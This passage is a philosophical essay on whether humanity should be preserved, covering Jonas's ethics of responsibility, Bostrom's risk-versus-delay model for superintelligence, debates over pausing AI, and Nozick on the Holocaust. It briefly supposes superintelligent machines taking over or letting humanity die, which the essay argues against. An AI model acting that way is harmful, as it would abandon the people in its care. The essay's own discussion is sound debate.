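The strongest defence of an unconditional duty to preserve humanity comes from the philosopher Hans Jonas. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), he argued that older ethics dealt mainly with how people treat their neighbours and contemporaries. Because modern technology can end human life or alter human nature, he thought it required a new principle. The Transnational's *The Imperative of Responsibility* (2023) translates this principle as requiring that the effects of our actions be "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life". Because that life must be "genuine", the survival of a population unable to take responsibility for anything would not satisfy him.

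Jonas did not base this on the rights of future people, since people who don't exist have no rights. His argument was roughly this:

1. Human beings can take responsibility for what they do, and nothing else we know of can.
2. Whoever has this capacity is obliged to make sure that it does not disappear from the world.
3. So there must be human beings in the future.

Jonas also thought that a person may risk his own life, for example on a dangerous operation, but that nobody may gamble with the existence or the essence of humanity as a whole. His principle is therefore closest to an absolute ban that also rules out such gambles.

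The second premise needs support. Someone who has made a promise must keep it, but she doesn't have to make sure that there will always be people who make promises. Jonas offered the example of a newborn baby, whose helplessness is enough to show anyone nearby that they ought to care for it. The example is powerful, but the baby already exists, while a generation that nobody has conceived includes no one who needs care yet. Theis (2019) explains in *The Ethics of Responsibility* that Jonas thought only metaphysics could justify the step from what is to what ought to be. Readers who don't share his metaphysics will probably find the premise attractive but unproved.

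Suppose they accept it, and machines then appear that can recognise obligations, act on them and answer for what they have done. Responsibility would no longer depend on human beings, so the argument would not show that human beings must continue. Jonas would have doubted that such machines were possible. In *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966), he argued that a living thing has a stake in its own existence because it must keep taking in matter from outside or die, whereas a machine serves only purposes that people have given it. But this claim about what machines can be may turn out to be false.

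His account of responsibility suggests a better reply. He thought that responsibility comes from having power over something vulnerable, as parents have over a baby. Superintelligent machines with power over people would then be responsible for them. If they let humanity die when they could easily have saved it, they would fail in the responsibility that was supposed to make them worthy successors. This is a good argument against a takeover or neglect, but a much weaker argument that people do wrong if they freely stop having children and leave responsible machines behind them.

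### Who would pay

Preserving human attributes would harm some people who want to change. A widower who has hardly left his house for ten years might want a treatment that reduces grief, and a government that values grief as a human attribute might forbid it. But if a tenth of the population would refuse the treatment anyway, grief will survive whatever he does, so making him suffer would not help preserve it. The case for coercion is stronger if private choices threaten the attribute everywhere, for example because employers hire only people who need no time off after a death. Even then, guaranteeing bereavement leave by law would be better than banning his treatment. Jonas was less careful about coercion and considered whether a well-informed tyranny might impose the necessary restraint more effectively than a democracy could.

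Preserving human attributes at all costs could also harm animals. In a passage reproduced on Zhurnaly, a personal website, Nozick asks whether you may snap your fingers to some music if you know that doing so will somehow kill 10,000 contented cows that nobody owns. Almost everyone thinks not. But if musical enjoyment had lexical priority, you should snap them even if it made the music only very slightly better. Jonas's followers have a reason to resist this, because *Responsibility to Nature?*, an article on his environmental ethics, treats nature itself as an object of moral responsibility. People slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, but preserving reason or love does not strictly require this, since vegetarians have both. Preservation would require such killing only if someone included meat-eating or hunting among the attributes to be preserved.

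Digital minds are a harder case because nobody knows whether they will have interests. No machine is worse off if people decide not to build conscious machines, but building them and keeping them in permanent servitude so that humans stay in charge may create millions of victims. People who want to protect human self-government therefore have a strong reason to find out whether such machines would be conscious before building them in large numbers.

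### Deaths from waiting

Preserving human attributes at all costs might do the most harm by delaying superintelligence. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) points out that about 170,000 people die every day, and thinks superintelligence could cure all diseases and reverse ageing. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who may die during an operation but will certainly die without one. He rejects the comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette.

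In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left. If superintelligence goes well, the death rate falls to that of healthy 20-year-olds, which would give people about 1,400 years. Let *x* be the chance that launching it immediately kills everyone. Launching it raises average life expectancy if:

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds whenever *x* is below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence raised the remaining 40 years to only 60, the limit would be 33 per cent.

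The 97 per cent figure is the point at which the gamble stops lengthening the average life, and Bostrom does not recommend taking every gamble below it. In a preface to a version he posted online, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he stresses that other important factors would affect which timeline is best overall. In his more complicated models, researchers can make AI safer over time, and most of these models favour either no delay or a delay of less than ten years. Very slow and very fast safety research both favour an early launch, because waiting achieves little in either case. Bostrom would often move quickly until the technology is ready, then pause for months or a few years while researchers study the real system.

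His calculation includes only people who are alive now. If everyone dies, each person loses 40 years, and the end of humanity adds nothing. We can change this by adding a loss of *L* years per living person for the disappearance of humanity and its attributes. Assuming for simplicity that humanity would be safe without superintelligence, launching is worthwhile if:

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 − *x* × *L* > 40, or *x* < 1,360 ÷ (1,400 + *L*)

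| Extra loss per living person (*L*) | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| 0 years | 97% |
| 1,400 years | 49% |
| 12,200 years | 10% |
| 134,600 years | 1% |

However large *L* is, the acceptable risk stays above zero. Under lexical priority it would be zero, but only on the assumption that humanity is otherwise safe. In reality, war and engineered diseases also threaten it. Someone who gave human attributes lexical priority would have to launch superintelligence if it would reduce the total danger to them, and refuse if it would increase that danger even slightly, however many people die of disease. So people who want to stop AI can't assume that "at all costs" supports their position.

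Anthropic's Dario Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that slowing down to gain "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, provided that researchers use the time to make AI safer. He knows that delay can also do harm, because his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

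At Bostrom's rate, about 62 million people die in a year, or 0.75 per cent of the world's population. Suppose AI would have saved all of them. That is surely too generous, since new treatments need trials and factories. Counting every life equally, a year's delay would still be worth it if it lowered the chance of everyone dying by about 0.75 percentage points. Two years' delay would need to lower it by about 1.5 points. Anyone who thinks the risk is 10 or 20 per cent, and that research could cut it by a quarter, should accept the delay Amodei describes, even if they give humanity no value beyond that of its individual members.

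Bostrom and Amodei may therefore disagree more about when safety research is most useful than about the value of a life. Bostrom expects the most progress once researchers have the finished system. Amodei thinks researchers can already learn a great deal from current models, and that a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense because the models then were too weak to learn from.

Others disagree about whether to slow AI development. The Swedish statistician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI and finds that position abhorrent. He is 58 and worries that AI may kill him before he reaches 65. In his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build it first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s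 “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replies that making the risk very small would take many years and probably an international agreement, and wants AI research paused as soon as possible. Anthropic has accepted a much shorter delay, putting off the start of training for its next leading model by at least six weeks, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*.

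### Nozick on the Holocaust

Giving humanity's disappearance extra weight assumes that it would be a loss beyond the deaths of individuals. Nozick came to doubt this. In *The Examined Life* (1989), he writes about the murder of two-thirds of Europe's Jews, including people whom the killers locked in synagogues and burned alive. He opens the chapter by calling the Holocaust so momentous that we cannot yet grasp its full significance (reproduced in Cafe Hayek, 2024). He goes on to suggest that humanity's end, which would have been a further loss before the Holocaust, would no longer be a special tragedy because the species was now so stained that it had lost its claim to continue.

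Nozick said he did not mean that humanity deserved to end, and that it would be monstrous for anyone to end it. A hostile review in Chronicles is therefore unfair when it says he declared that an impartial observer from another galaxy would think our species "deserves to be destroyed". *Arguments for Why Preventing Human Extinction is Wrong*, a forum post that surveys such arguments without endorsing them, does include the claim that humanity deserves extinction as a punishment for the Holocaust, slavery and the world wars. This fails as a theory of punishment because it would punish the descendants of the victims and every newborn child along with the guilty.

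Nozick's own claim is harder to answer, because he was not proposing to punish anybody. But it is odd to judge the whole species by the murderers. The people they murdered were human too, and so were those who risked their lives to hide Jewish families. If cruelty on that scale can stain humanity as a whole, it is unclear why courage and kindness should not also count. Nozick thought humanity might redeem itself if people came to feel the suffering of others as their own, and they could do that only if humanity continued.

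The philosopher Emil Fackenheim, whom the Nazis had imprisoned at Sachsenhausen, drew nearly the opposite conclusion. He held that Jews must survive as Jews and remember the victims, to avoid giving Hitler a posthumous victory. His commandment concerned the Jewish people, but the duty to remember applies more widely, since nobody would remember the victims if humanity ended without successors. Jonas, whose mother was murdered at Auschwitz, still concluded that there ought to be human beings. Wiese devotes part of a book to the Holocaust's effect on Jonas's life and thought.

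These replies do not prove that humanity has a value of its own, but they show that the Holocaust gives us little reason to deny it. A town where a massacre took place may have songs and a dialect worth keeping, and its people can keep them without forgetting the dead. Nozick's doubt is a stronger objection to lexical priority, because someone even slightly unsure whether humanity's end would be a special loss should hesitate to let a million patients die to make that end one-billionth less likely.

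### Keeping choices open

If we don't know which human attributes matter most, we have a reason to prefer choices that later generations can undo. A country that lets people try the grief treatment for a year can learn from their experience and change its policy, which it couldn't do if it had removed the capacity for grief from everyone's descendants. The reversible policy appeals to people who disagree about grief, because each side keeps the chance to persuade the other.

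Keeping options open works better as advice about irreversible losses than as a general rule. After smallpox was eradicated, laboratories in the United States and Russia kept samples of the virus. Destroying them would be irreversible, and governments have put off the decision for decades in case the samples prove useful. But as long as the samples exist, the virus could escape. Some options are also not worth keeping. A society that abolishes slavery, for example, should not try to make it easy to bring back.

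A choice can also be reversible in principle even if nobody will want to reverse it. Doctors might be able to restore the capacity for grief after twenty-two generations without it, but the guests at the dinner party would see no point in asking them to. To keep the choice open, some people would have to retain the capacity and be free to argue for keeping it.

Keeping the choice about superintelligence open might require a lot of power. Bostrom warns that enforcing a pause on AI could create a strong control apparatus and push the world towards totalitarianism, and that a short moratorium could become a permanent ban. A government that had built such an apparatus to keep humanity's options open might be very hard to remove. These risks are a reason to give any pause a fixed end, or to make its length depend on evidence. In one of Bostrom's models, developers launch early if a system keeps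 passing safety tests and wait longer if it keeps failing them.

Waiting is irreversible for some people under any such policy. If researchers spend two years making AI safer and this delays a cure for some cancer by as long, humanity can still decide what to become, but without the people who died of that cancer in the meantime.
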